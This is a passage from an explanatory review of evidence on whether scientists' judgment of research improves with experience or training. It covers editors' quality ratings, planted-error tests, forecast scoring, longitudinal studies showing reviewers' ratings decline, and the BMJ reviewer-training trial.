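# Do Experience and Training Improve Scientists' Judgment of Research?

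## What is good judgment of research, and how can it be measured?

Scientists spend much of their working lives judging other people's research. They review manuscripts, score grant proposals, guess which experiments will work and decide which published findings to build on. These tasks require evaluative judgment, which is the ability to tell good research from bad or to foresee what a study will find. This ability is distinct from the ability to carry out research, so a chemist who is excellent at lab work may not be especially good at spotting the weak paper among ten.

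Whether this skill improves with practice matters because science already relies on its senior members to judge research. *Peer Review in Health Sciences* (2003) calls it conventional wisdom that the best reviewers are "senior, accomplished scholars", because they have the experience. Plans for research run by AI systems rely on the same idea, with AI doing the experiments while people set the priorities and judge the results. Professors are the obvious choice for that job if judgment improves over a career, but if it doesn't, rank is a poor way to choose judges and we need a better one.

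Most of the evidence on scientists' judgment comes from peer review, in which researchers assess a manuscript before publication or a grant proposal before funding. A journal editor sends the manuscript to a few people who know the subject. These reviewers, who are usually unpaid and anonymous, each write a report and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection, and the editor decides. Editors want comments on a paper's reliability, originality, relevance and fit with the journal, according to *Evidence on peer review*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*. Funding agencies such as the US National Institutes of Health and the European Research Council also use peer review to allocate billions of dollars, according to the introduction to *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*.

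In AI research, large conferences play the role that journals play in other fields. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2025) describes the usual process. Authors submit papers, the conference matches each paper with reviewers, the reviewers send in reports and ratings, the authors reply, and a meta-reviewer, who oversees the reviews of many papers, makes the decision. By 2025 most of the major AI conferences were receiving more than 10,000 submissions each. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) lists learning how to evaluate research among the reasons junior scientists review papers.

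There is no definitive record of which papers were good, so researchers can't directly mark reviewers' judgments right or wrong. Instead, they use three substitutes: editors' ratings of reviewers' reports, the number of deliberately planted errors a reviewer finds, and the accuracy of forecasts.

### Scores from editors

A review quality score is a rating, usually from 1 to 5, that an editor gives to a reviewer's report. Much of the evidence on these scores comes from one journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, whose editors had rated every review for over fifteen years when Callaham and Tercier described the system in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (2007). The editors combine their assessments of six defined components of a good review into one score. A 1 or 2 means unsatisfactory, 3 satisfactory, 4 superior and 5 outstanding, or "hard to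 improve". The journal stops using reviewers who regularly get 1s and 2s, so low scores are rare. Of the 2,856 reviews that Callaham and Tercier analysed, only 189 scored below 3 and 1,950 scored 4 or 5, so any difference between groups of reviewers has to show up within a narrow range at the top of the scale.

The score records how useful a report seemed to the editor who had to act on it, and is weaker evidence of whether the reviewer was right. An editor can see that a report is detailed and well argued, but may not be able to tell that its main statistical objection is mistaken or that the reviewer missed a fatal flaw in the paper.

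In *Reliability of editors' subjective quality ratings of peer reviews of manuscripts*, Callaham, Baxt and colleagues (1998) examined how consistent editors' ratings were across 4,161 reviews of 973 manuscripts by 395 reviewers at one journal over three and a half years. The intraclass correlation for reviewers was 0.44, on a scale where 0 means a reviewer's scores resemble each other no more than they resemble anyone else's, and 1 means each reviewer gets the same score every time. The correlations for editors and manuscripts were lower, at 0.24 and 0.12, so the score depended more on who wrote the review than on who graded it or which paper it concerned.

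The paper takes the 0.44 to mean that differences between reviewers accounted for 20% of the variation in scores. The 20% appears to be 0.44 squared, but an intraclass correlation is usually read directly as the share of variation, which would be 44%. Either way, more than half of the variation came from something other than the reviewer, so a single score is weak evidence about a reviewer and an average is much better. By the Spearman–Brown formula for averaging repeated measurements, the mean of nine scores would have a reliability of about 0.88 if one score has 0.44, and about 0.69 if one score has 0.20.

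Averaging removes noise but not a bias that the graders share. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, tested for such biases at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. There, 7,740 volunteer authors, reviewers and meta-reviewers rated the quality of 9,870 reviews on a scale from 1 to 7. As part of this exercise, the team ran a randomised trial. They padded one review of each of ten papers without adding anything of substance, by repeating the summary under other headings, writing out the multiple-choice answers in words, and pasting in the paper's own abstract. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755. Then 458 people who had not handled the papers were randomly assigned to rate either an original review or a padded one.

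The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review was higher than a randomly chosen rating of its original 64% of the time, with ties split evenly; 50% would mean that length made no difference. On the scale in Goldberg and colleagues' 2023 preprint, a 3 is a fair review and a 4 is a good one in which "nothing stands out", so repetition alone raised the average review from just under "good" to somewhat above it. Raters overrated the padded reviews most on coverage, judging that they dealt with more of what a review should address when they did not.

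The same data show how much individual raters differ. When two people had each rated the same two reviews, and neither had given them equal marks, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time; coin-flipping would give 50%. The team also fitted a simple model,

score = quality of the review + the rater's habitual leniency + chance,

and estimated how much each part varies. Setting the variance of quality at 1, leniency among outside raters had a variance of 0.44 and chance 1.47. Quality then accounts for 1/2.91, or about a third, of the variation in single scores. Under the model, the average of ten independent raters would raise that share to about 84%.

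Some experiments on peer review ask a paper's authors to grade the reviews, but authors are poorly placed to do this because they favour reviews that recommend acceptance. Goldberg and colleagues matched 418 pairs of reviews of similar length and with similar marks from neutral raters. In each pair, the same author had rated one review that recommended accepting a paper and one that recommended rejecting it. Authors rated the favourable reviews 1.4 points higher.

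These results are limited because the raters were volunteers who knew they were in a study and their ratings had no consequences. Those in the padding trial also had not worked through the manuscript as a journal editor does, so an editor may be harder to fool. But the meta-reviewers, whose job is closest to an editor's, also preferred the padded versions, by 0.39 points. This could bias comparisons between junior and senior reviewers, because if senior reviewers write shorter reports, editors may rate those reports lower for brevity even when the reviewers judged the paper just as well.

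### Planted errors

A planted-error test measures reviewers' judgment without relying on an editor's opinion. Researchers put known flaws into a real or invented manuscript, send it out for review and count how many of the flaws each reviewer reports. *Who reviews the reviewers?* (Baxt, Waeckerle, Berlin and Callaham, 1998) tested whether a fictitious manuscript could be used to evaluate a journal's reviewers. Because everyone reviews the same text, scores are easier to compare than in ordinary reviewing, where some people get much harder manuscripts than others.

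Callaham and Tercier later wrote that reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* detected planted flaws about as well as reviewers at a large general medical journal and a small Scandinavian-language one. The similar results are reassuring about the test, but reviewers often missed the flaws. When the editors of one general medical journal put eight errors into a paper, a few reviewers commented on four or five, more found one or two, and many found none.

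Planted errors can also be used to check editors' scores, because the same reviewers can be assessed both ways. Callaham and colleagues studied 124 reviewers who had assessed a fictitious manuscript with planted flaws and whose ordinary reports editors had been rating. The correlation between a reviewer's average rating and the number of flaws reported was 0.53, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. This is the best support for editors' scores, but it is partial, since the ratings account for only about 28% of the variation in flaws found.

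The same study tested two simpler measures, how often a reviewer recommended acceptance and how often the reviewer agreed with the editor's eventual decision. Both correlated only weakly with editors' ratings (−0.34 and 0.26), and neither predicted well which reviewers would spot the flaws.

A planted-error test measures how well reviewers spot faults that somebody thought of in advance. These tend to be faults of method, because a botched randomisation is easier to insert than a dull question. The test therefore reveals little about how well reviewers judge originality or importance, which editors also ask about. It can also penalise sound judgment. A reviewer who sees one fatal flaw, recommends rejection and stops writing has served the editor well, but scores one out of eight. The great merit of counting errors is that the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste, which is why the *BMJ*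 used planted errors in its trial of reviewer training. That trial provided the data for Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), *What errors do peer reviewers detect*.

### Forecasts scored against results

In a forecasting test, a researcher describes either an experiment whose result nobody has seen or a published study that another team is about to repeat (a replication). People predict what will happen, and the researcher compares their predictions with the outcome. These tests don't rely on reports or editors. The difficulty is choosing how to score the predictions, because the common scores reward different things.

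Suppose a health service tries three reminder letters to see which brings the most people in for screening. Beforehand, two people forecast how many percentage points each letter will add to attendance. They also state the probability that each letter will add more than 5 points.

| | Letter A | Letter B | Letter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rise (points) | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Ruth's forecast | 12 | 15 | 21 |
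| Omar's forecast | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ruth's probability of a rise above 5 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Omar's probability of a rise above 5 | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Did it rise by more than 5? (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Absolute error is the distance between forecast and result, ignoring direction. Ruth's errors are 10, 11 and 12 points, an average of 11. Omar's are 4, 1 and 5, an average of 3.3, so he is much more accurate on this measure.

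Rank-order correlation measures how well the order of the forecasts matches the order of the actual results, regardless of the forecasts' size. It runs from −1, the worst score, to 1. With *n* items, and *d* the gap between an item's forecast rank and its actual rank, the formula is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)). Ruth ranked all three letters correctly, so every *d* is 0 and she scores 1. Omar ranked them in reverse, so his gaps are 2, 0 and 2, their squares add up to 8, and he scores 1 − 48/24 = −1.

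The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Ruth's three gaps are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.05, which gives (0.64 + 0.81 + 0.0025)/3, or 0.48. Omar's are 0.55, 0.50 and 0.55, which gives 0.29. Lower is better. Both did worse than someone who always says 50%, which scores 0.25, and Ruth did much worse.

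Ruth knows which letter works best but greatly overestimates all of them, while Omar has the scale roughly right but doesn't know which letter to send. A laboratory head choosing which of three experiments to fund would want Ruth's judgment, though a finance officer asking whether any of the letters will pay for itself might do better with Omar's. Ruth's error is also easier to correct, because subtracting 11 from each of her forecasts gives 1, 4 and 10, with an average error of 0.7. No such adjustment would fix Omar's ordering. The same group of people can therefore look like good or bad forecasters, depending on whether a study reports only absolute error or only rank order.

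Forecasts have the advantage of being scored against data, such as attendance figures, rather than against the opinion of an editor who may share a reviewer's blind spots. But a single experiment can mislead, especially a small one, and then a forecaster who judged the true effect correctly is scored as wrong. Forecasts also cover only questions that are answered within a study's lifetime, and they cannot show whether a question was worth asking or whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data. Success may also depend on topic expertise, meaning experience with the particular subject, which is separate from rank. A doctoral student who has spent three years on reminder letters has more of it than a professor who has spent thirty on something else.

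### Comparing people and following one person

"Do scientists judge better with experience?" can mean two things. One is whether today's senior scientists judge better than today's junior ones, with seniority measured by academic rank, citations or years since training. The other is whether individual scientists judge better late in their careers than they did early on. People often cite an answer to one question as if it settled the other.

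Callaham and Tercier compared 306 reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They asked about the reviewers' rank, training and years since residency, and checked whether these were related to the scores their reviews received over four years. Callaham and McCulloch tracked reviewers' scores at the same journal over 14 years, in a study summarised by the European Association of Science Editors (EASE, 2011).

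A snapshot comparing reviewers with different amounts of experience can mislead even when every score is accurate. For example, each reviewer might improve by 0.1 points per decade, but those who trained twenty years ago might have started 0.5 points below today's newcomers, perhaps because medical schools taught less statistics then. The veterans would now score 0.3 points below the newcomers, so the snapshot would link experience with worse reviews even though every veteran had improved. A snapshot can also make experience look more beneficial than it is, if the weaker reviewers of the older generation dropped out long ago.

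Following the same people removes those differences, because each reviewer is compared with their own earlier scores, but it introduces others. Over 14 years, editors change and their standards may drift. Reviewers also get older, more senior and busier as they gain practice, so we can't tell from a change in scores which of these caused it. A journal that keeps reviewers because of a few high early scores will also keep some who were merely lucky, and their later scores will fall even if their judgment never changes. Luck can have a large effect when more than half of the variation in single scores has nothing to do with the reviewer, as in the 1998 data.

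## Do journal reviewers get better with years of experience?

Researchers first approached this question by comparing reviewers within a single journal. Stossel (1985) examined a year of reviews for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*. Evans, McNutt and Fletcher studied 201 reviewers for the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* in *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews* (1993). Black and colleagues (1998) studied the reviewers of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*, and Kliewer and colleagues (2005) studied a year of reviews for a radiology journal, the *American Journal of Roentgenology*. Callaham and Tercier (2007) surveyed 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. All five studies used editors' ratings to measure review quality.

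| Study | Journal | Younger reviewers | Reviewers of higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stossel | *Journal of Clinical Investigation* | Not studied | Worst reviews, among those who also had a reputation as leaders |
| Evans and colleagues | *Journal of General Internal Medicine* | Better if under 40 | No difference after allowing for other characteristics |
| Black and colleagues | *BMJ* | Better if under 40 | No difference by academic appointment |
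| Kliewer and colleagues | *American Journal of Roentgenology* | Better, with the largest drop at 60 | No difference |
| Callaham and Tercier | *Annals of Emergency Medicine* | Slightly better in the first ten years after training | No difference |

Higher-ranked reviewers did not write better reports in any of the five studies, but younger reviewers did in all four that examined age. The evidence is uneven, though, and Stossel's result is both the most striking and the least secure. His high-status reviewers wrote the lowest proportion of good reviews and turned down the most requests, but some of the editors decided who counted as a leader in the field, by a method the study did not specify. The editors also used a three-point scale not found in the other studies.

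Evans and colleagues had an editor grade each report from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. Of the 201 reviewers, 86 (43%) produced a good report, graded 4 or 5. The share was 51% among assistant professors and fellows, the most junior groups, 39% among associate professors and 37% among full professors. This is weak evidence that higher-ranked reviewers write worse reports, because chance alone would produce a trend that strong about one time in nine if rank made no difference. The trend also disappeared when the analysis considered all the reviewers' characteristics together, but reviewers under 40 still did better.

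In the same study, a reviewer had an 87% chance of writing a good report if he or she was under 40, came from a top institution, was well known to the editor and did not know who had written the manuscript. The chance was 7% for a reviewer who met none of these conditions. But the 87% is based on only about eight people, the 4% of reviewers who met all four. Two of the conditions also have little to do with ability. The journal decides whether to hide the authors' names, and an editor who knows a reviewer well may have learned from earlier reports that this person is good.

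Black and colleagues used a previously tested rating scale. Only being under 40 and having trained in epidemiology or statistics were associated with better reviews. Together they accounted for 2% of the variation in quality, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.14. Publication record, current research, membership of a funding body and a seat on an editorial board made no difference. Kliewer and colleagues found a much stronger link between greater age and worse reviews, but they reported simple correlations and did not adjust for anything else. Most relevant here, they found no significant association between years of reviewing and scores, even though age and reviewing experience usually rise together.

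### The emergency medicine survey

Callaham and Tercier had the most detailed information about reviewers' backgrounds. Their 306 reviewers were on average 15.7 years past residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Of these reviewers, 61% were associate or full professors, 62% had led a funded research project, 57% had taken formal training in appraising research and 31% had a degree in epidemiology or statistics. Callaham and Tercier compared acceptable reports (3 to 5) with unacceptable ones (1 or 2), which matters to a journal that is short of reviewers. They also compared excellent reports (4 or 5) with satisfactory ones (3), which matters to a journal with plenty of volunteers.

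Rank, leading a project and training in appraisal did not predict whether reviewers wrote acceptable or excellent reports. In an analysis of all the characteristics together, reviewers who had assessed grant proposals had 1.89 times the odds of writing an acceptable report, and those on a journal's editorial board had 1.79 times the odds of writing an excellent one. Reviewers who worked in a university-run hospital did better in both comparisons, while members of institutional review boards, the committees that check whether research on people is ethical, did worse. Callaham and Tercier's analysis did not support their guess that committee service might simply be a sign of seniority.

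The paper is inconsistent about whether youth predicted better reviews. The abstract lists "relative youth", meaning less than ten years since finishing training, as a significant predictor in the analysis that combined all the characteristics. In the results, youth appears only in the simpler analysis that takes one characteristic at a time, where younger reviewers had 1.66 times the odds of an acceptable report and 1.31 times the odds of an excellent one. For the combined analysis, the results list grant review, university hospitals, editorial boards and ethics committees as predictors, and state that no other experience or training variable predicted the outcome. The conclusions also leave youth out. The detailed results are a better guide than the abstract, so the safer reading is that younger reviewers did slightly better, but that the difference was no longer statistically clear once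 other characteristics were included.

In any case, the advantage of younger reviewers is small. If 71% of the satisfactory-or-better reports by longer-serving reviewers earned a 4 or 5, odds 1.31 times as high would put the figure for younger reviewers at 76%. An editor who chose between two reviewers on this basis would rarely notice the benefit.

Callaham and Tercier also used the area under the curve to measure how well their models could tell good reports from weaker ones. This area is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen good report above a randomly chosen weaker one. Their models scored 0.52 and 0.53, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. Single ratings are very noisy, which makes any prediction look worse, but the results did not change when they used each reviewer's average rating instead.

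The models may have done badly partly because the journal had already dropped its weakest reviewers. If some kind of experience separates competent reviewers from very poor ones, that difference might not show up among the reviewers who remained. The study also included no newly appointed reviewers, because too few joined each year, so it can't show how much a complete beginner gains from the first few reviews.

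### A count across 740 journals

These studies each cover one medical journal. *Measuring the developmental function of peer review* (Garcia-Costa, Squazzoni and colleagues, 2022) covers 1.3 million reports from 2018 to 2020, written for 740 Elsevier journals across every area of research. That was too many to grade by hand, so the researchers counted words. They built a dictionary of 1,565 terms under ten headings, including methods, statistics, limitations and writing. For each heading, a program counted the matching terms in a report and converted the count into a position between 0 and 1 relative to other reports. The average of the ten positions is the report's "developmental" score, which is supposed to indicate how much the report helps authors improve their paper.

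The team measured seniority by the years since a reviewer's first publication. Reviewers more than 18 years past that point scored about 8% lower than junior ones, but the gap varied by sex and field. In social science and economics journals, the team's regression coefficients add up to a score of 0.63 for women in their first five years and 0.54 for women past 18 years. Men in the same fields scored 0.54 and 0.55, so senior men did no worse than junior men. In the physical sciences, senior reviewers of both sexes scored about 0.06 lower than junior ones.

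The sample is large enough that these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but a large sample doesn't make the measure more accurate. A program that counts words about statistics can't tell a correct objection from a mistaken one, and a long report has more chances to use the right words. Garcia-Costa and colleagues suggest that senior reviewers may be more concise or have less time, and that junior reviewers may be trying to impress editors who will one day handle their own manuscripts. The study also compares different people at one time, so it can't show whether anyone's reports changed over a career.

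### Following the same reviewers for 14 years

After Callaham and Tercier's paper came out, a reader asked whether reviewers who start well stay good. Callaham (2007) replied in *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* that good reviewers on average go on producing good reviews for many years, though "a modest proportion will deteriorate". He said that he and his colleagues had not examined this thoroughly. When he did so with the biostatistician Charles McCulloch, the results were less encouraging.

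Callaham and McCulloch (2011) analysed 14,808 reviews that 1,499 people wrote for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* between 1994 and 2008. The journal's editors, 84 in total, had rated the reports on a five-point scale as they came in. The average reviewer's score fell by about 0.04 points a year. Davis notes in *That Certain Age*, a commentary on the paper, that even the best reviewers lost about 0.03 points a year. Overall, 92% of reviewers declined and 8% improved, by very small amounts.

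Earlier work at the journal found that editors regard a change of half a point as important. At the average decline of 0.04 points a year, a reviewer would take 12.5 years to fall that far. According to figures quoted by Retraction Watch, a blog that covers withdrawn papers, only 3% of reviewers would do so in under five years, and the reviewer declining fastest would take 3.2 years. Another 35% would take five to ten years, 28% ten to 15, 12% 15 to 20, and 22% at least 20.

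An editor would therefore notice the decline only over a long period. The 2,856 ratings in Callaham and Tercier's survey had a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 0.87 points, so a reviewer who loses 0.4 points over ten years drops by less than half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a report from the start of the decade would be rated above one from the end about 63% of the time. An average reviewer's loss over ten years is thus about as large as the gain from repetition alone in the NeurIPS conference trial, where padded reviews beat the originals 64% of the time, although the two studies used different scales and different raters.

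The 92% figure (1,379 of 1,499 reviewers) probably comes from model estimates, not from a separate line fitted to each reviewer's scores. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?*, a later trial at the same journal, describes a statistical model that estimates each reviewer's trend while allowing for trends within and between editors, and Callaham and McCulloch probably used the same method. Such models pull a reviewer's estimated trend towards the group average when there is little data on that reviewer, and here there were about ten reviews each. The data support an average decline with modest differences between reviewers, but they are much weaker evidence about any particular reviewer.

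Science News' *Peer review* reports an earlier version of the analysis, which Callaham presented at a congress in Vancouver. It covered roughly 1,000 people who had reviewed at least two manuscripts. The average decline was again 0.04 a year, but only about 3% of reviewers improved, compared with 8% in the later version. Callaham said it would take an editor 25 years to notice the improvement in that 3% as a group. The average trend barely changed between the two versions while the share of improvers did, which is another reason to rely on the average.

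The journal's overall average did not decline even though its reviewers did, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the change. According to Reisz (2010), in *Time and experience are no friends of peer review*, new reviewers raised the average and then declined too. If the journal replaces a tenth of its reviewers every year, and the newcomers score 0.4 points higher than the people they replace, the average rises by 0.04, which exactly offsets a year's decline among the other reviewers.

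The decline in reviewers' ratings could come from reviewers whose early ratings were high by luck. Their ratings should fall quickly and then level off, so the decline should look steep among people who served briefly and shallow among people who served for years. Callaham and McCulloch found that the rate of decline did not depend on length of service, which counts against luck as the main cause. However, the model pulls short records towards the average, which would make such a difference harder to detect.

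They also found that better-than-average reviewers declined at about half the rate of the others. Some of this link is built into the calculation, because a reviewer whose ratings fall quickly ends up with a lower average, so the finding does not necessarily mean that ability protects people against decline.

### Did the editors change?

The ratings editors give a reviewer can fall because the editors have become stricter. Callaham and McCulloch adjusted for differences in how editors rated, so a harsh new editor could not alone have produced the decline. A change in standards shared by all the editors is much harder to rule out.

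The difficulty is that a reviewer's length of service is always the current year minus the year of joining. Suppose the scores follow this pattern:

score = starting level − 0.04 × (current year − year of joining).

One explanation is that editors' standards stayed the same, every year's recruits began at the same level, and each reviewer got worse by 0.04 a year. Another is that no reviewer got worse, but editors became stricter by 0.04 a year and each year's recruits were 0.04 better than the previous year's. Both explanations predict the same scores for every reviewer in every year, and both keep the journal's average score constant if turnover is steady. No statistical method can distinguish them without an outside assumption about the recruits or the editors.

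For the rival explanation to account for the whole decline, recruits would have had to improve by 0.56 points over 14 years, more than the half point that editors regard as important, and the editors' standards would have had to rise at the same pace. It more plausibly explains part of the decline. If training in research appraisal spread among young doctors in the 1990s, for example, and editors came to expect more, some of the decline would come from higher standards rather than worse reviewing. For this reason, 0.04 points a year is better treated as an upper estimate of how much reviewers got worse. However, the editors gave less work to reviewers whose ratings fell, so those who declined most may have fewer reviews in the data, which would make the estimate too low.

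### Worse judgment or shorter reports?

A review that reaches the correct verdict in three sentences can get a low rating from an editor, just as it can get a low score on a planted-error test. For this reason, one reader commenting under Davis's article argued that the scores reflect a reviewer's willingness to be useful more than ability. Davis replied that usefulness to editors and authors is valid to measure, because there is no agreed external standard for manuscript quality. Both are right, but only the reader's point bears on whether experience improves judgment.

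Callaham and McCulloch note that most reviewers say their reviews have become shorter with experience and focus more on methods and larger issues, but only 25% think their reviews have improved. Julian Davis, a former editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Endocrinology*, told Reisz that new reviewers sometimes gave more detail while experienced ones looked at "the bigger picture". He found both useful and would not say which was better. Another editor complained to Retraction Watch that new reviewers often sent lists of comments without any narrative or interpretation.

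The NeurIPS trial makes it plausible that shorter reports would get lower ratings even if reviewers' judgment hadn't changed. But at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, reviewers' average ratings correlated with the number of planted flaws they found, so a falling rating is some evidence about the ability to find faults. That correlation compares different people at one time, however, so it doesn't show that a reviewer whose rating drops by 0.4 points over ten years misses more errors than before. Finding out would take repeated planted-error tests on the same reviewers, which Callaham and McCulloch did not have.

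### Time, motivation, age and knowledge

Even if the reports did get worse, the reviewers may not have lost any ability. Callaham and McCulloch point out that reviewing is usually unpaid and that senior people receive more attractive offers, such as leadership posts and research of their own. In a comment under the Retraction Watch article, Callaham called motivation "the key issue" and wrote that he still reviewed occasionally but was no longer willing to set out all his concerns in the detail he once had. He added that many manuscripts now fell into categories he recognised at once. In a comment under Davis's article, a former reviewer for the journal recalled spending hours on each early report because the invitation had felt like an honour, but said that twenty years later requests felt like a chore.

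This explanation is believable, but the available measurements of time give it limited support. Black and colleagues asked reviewers how long they had spent on a report, and the answers did not predict its quality. Evans and colleagues found that extra time helped only in a comparison that did not account for other characteristics. In *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers*, Kulstad (2007) pointed out that Callaham and Tercier had not asked about time in their 2007 survey, and suggested a simple question, such as whether a review took more or less than four hours. Comparing different reviewers in this way may miss the effect, because a slow reviewer may be careful or may be struggling with the material. The motivation theory predicts that the *same* person writes worse reports when spending less time on them, and none of these studies measured that.

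Someone other than the named reviewer may also have written the report. Several academics commenting under the Retraction Watch article said that busy professors in their fields pass reviews to doctoral students and postdocs, sometimes without checking the result. Callaham agreed that this happens. His journal asks reviewers to get permission first, but it very rarely received such requests. Where delegation is common, ratings of a professor's reviews partly reflect the work of students and postdocs, which makes comparisons of senior and junior reviewers much harder to interpret.

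Cognitive ageing has attracted the most attention as an explanation, but it fits the data least well. Callaham and McCulloch cite research showing that doctors' performance declines with age. But the reviewers in the 2007 survey were on average less than 16 years past residency, so most were probably in middle age. In the studies at the *BMJ* and the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, reviewers under 40 did better, and mental decline seems unlikely to explain a difference between people aged 38 and 45. Ageing could matter more for the oldest reviewers, as the drop at 60 in the radiology data suggests. Davis found loss of motivation a more convincing explanation, but acknowledged that he might be hoping so because he was approaching middle age.

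Outdated knowledge would affect people earlier. A doctor who learned statistics in 1985 may not know the methods in a 2005 paper, even if he or she is as sharp as ever. This would explain why the youngest reviewers do best and why statistical training helped at the *BMJ*, and it would produce a gradual decline like the one Callaham and McCulloch observed. The evidence is indirect, because none of the studies tested what reviewers knew. A study could compare reviewers' reports on papers that use new methods with their reports on papers that use old ones. If knowledge is the problem, senior reviewers should fall behind mainly on the new methods, whereas tired or busy reviewers should do worse on both.

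As Callaham and McCulloch say, the cause hardly matters to an editor, because the journal gets a weaker report either way. But it matters a great deal when choosing people to judge research. A professor who writes thin reports because reviewing is unpaid might judge very well if it were their main job, but one whose knowledge is twenty years old would not judge well however much time they had. Lost motivation and greater brevity together fit the evidence better than ageing does, but the ratings alone can't distinguish them from outdated knowledge.

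### Experienced referees recommend acceptance more often

Hrazdil, Král and colleagues (2026), in *On the determinants of journal rejection rates*, studied reviewers' recommendations at the *Journal of Financial Economics*, which rejects around nine in ten submissions. The data cover 23,929 reports by 1,941 reviewers from 1994 to 2020, and include how many reports each reviewer wrote and how many of those recommended acceptance.

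Referees who had written more reports recommended acceptance more often. On average, a referee recommended accepting 6.6% of manuscripts. In the analysis that accounted for the most other characteristics, referees who had written twice as many reports had an acceptance rate about 2.6 percentage points higher. None of the 472 referees who wrote only one report recommended acceptance. Older referees were also more favourable. Referees many years past their doctorate recommended acceptance more often, but most of that difference disappeared once the analysis included the number of reports. Referees who had published more papers in the journal were harsher, while those with a higher h-index were more favourable.

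Hrazdil and colleagues suggest that established referees care less about competing and more about helping colleagues succeed. They may be right, but the records cannot show whether any referee changed, because they give only career totals. Editors may also stop inviting referees who reject everything, since they need to find the one paper in ten worth publishing. Referees with long records would then be favourable because editors kept inviting the favourable ones.

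A higher acceptance rate also doesn't mean better or worse judgment, because the data don't measure the quality of the manuscripts. Suppose three referees each read 20 papers, of which two deserve publication. Anna rejects all 20 and is right about 18. Ben accepts two poor papers and rejects the two good ones, so he is right about 16. Carla accepts only the two good ones and is right about all 20. Ben and Carla have the same acceptance rate, which is higher than Anna's, but Ben is less accurate than Anna and Carla is more accurate. Editors may also send their most promising submissions to the referees they trust most, in which case experienced referees would accept more papers because they had better ones to read.

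At *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, editors tended to give somewhat lower ratings to reviewers who recommended acceptance more often. If doctors, like the finance reviewers, become more lenient as they review more, some of the 0.04-point yearly decline in their ratings could come from editors' preference for critical reports, whether or not the criticism was right.

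## Does training make reviewers better?

If outdated knowledge is part of the reason reviewers' ratings fall, teaching them should help. Several journals have tried this, mostly with short courses because reviewers are volunteers and editors have little time to teach. Researchers at the *BMJ* ran the largest trial, and researchers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* ran several smaller ones.

### A day's training at the *BMJ*

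Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, recruited 609 of the journal's reviewers, about half of those they considered, and randomly divided them into three groups. (A later paper on the same trial gives the number as 607.) One group attended a full-day workshop on what the journal's editors want from a review and how to appraise a randomised controlled trial, an experiment that assigns treatments by chance. Another received a self-teaching package by post, made from the workshop's materials. The control group received no training.

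To test them, the team disguised three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers assessed one paper before the training, a second paper two to three months after it, and the third at about six months. All three papers dealt with ways of organising clinical work that apply across health care, so no specialty had an advantage. Two researchers counted the major errors each reviewer reported, without knowing which group the reviewer was in. Two editors also rated each review from 1 to 5 on an eight-item scale. The team had decided in advance that only a difference of at least 0.4 on that scale would matter to an editor.

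| | No training | Workshop | Self-teaching package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors found, 2–3 months after training (of 9) | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Major errors found, about 6 months after (of 9) | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |
| Rated quality, 2–3 months after (1 to 5) | 2.56 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Recommended rejection, 2–3 months after | 76% | 84% | 92% |

Two to three months after training, the package group found one more major error than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37), and the workshop group found 0.83 more (0.47 to 1.19). Before training, the number of errors found had a standard deviation of 1.9, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing. One extra error is therefore about half a standard deviation, a respectable gain for a day's study. But the trained reviewers still missed about six of the nine errors. Their reviews were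 also rated only slightly higher than the control group's, by 0.29 points for the package and 0.16 for the workshop, and both gains fell short of 0.4.

By six months, Schroter and colleagues could no longer find clear evidence of a benefit. The trained reviewers found more errors in the last paper than in the one before, but the control group improved by more, so the package group's lead shrank from 1.00 errors to 0.66 and the workshop group's from 0.83 to 0.47. The remaining leads were not statistically significant after the team adjusted for reviewers' earlier scores and for the number of comparisons.

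The control group may have improved because the last paper's errors were easier to spot, because weaker reviewers had dropped out, or because reviewing two similar papers was useful practice. All the reviewers read the papers in the same order, so the data can't separate these explanations.

Many people dropped out, and only 418 completed the last review. Those who left early had found fewer errors at the start than those who stayed (2.11 versus 2.67). Of the roughly 200 people assigned to the package, 120 returned the next review. Schroter and colleagues suspected that some of the others didn't reply because they had never used the package. If so, the remaining group would be unusually diligent, making the package look better than it was.

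The researchers calculated that the package's early advantage in rated quality would stop being significant only if the missing reviewers would have scored 0.46 points below the others. The reviewers who later dropped out had scored 0.13 points lower at the start, so dropout alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But the researchers assumed that the missing reviewers would have fallen short by the same amount in every group, which would be wrong if the package drove away the less diligent reviewers in only one group.

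### Better judgment or harsher judgment?

The change in recommendations lasted longest. At six months, 91% of the package group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group. Schroter and colleagues considered this the only improvement that was more than slight, because papers with so many flaws should have been rejected.

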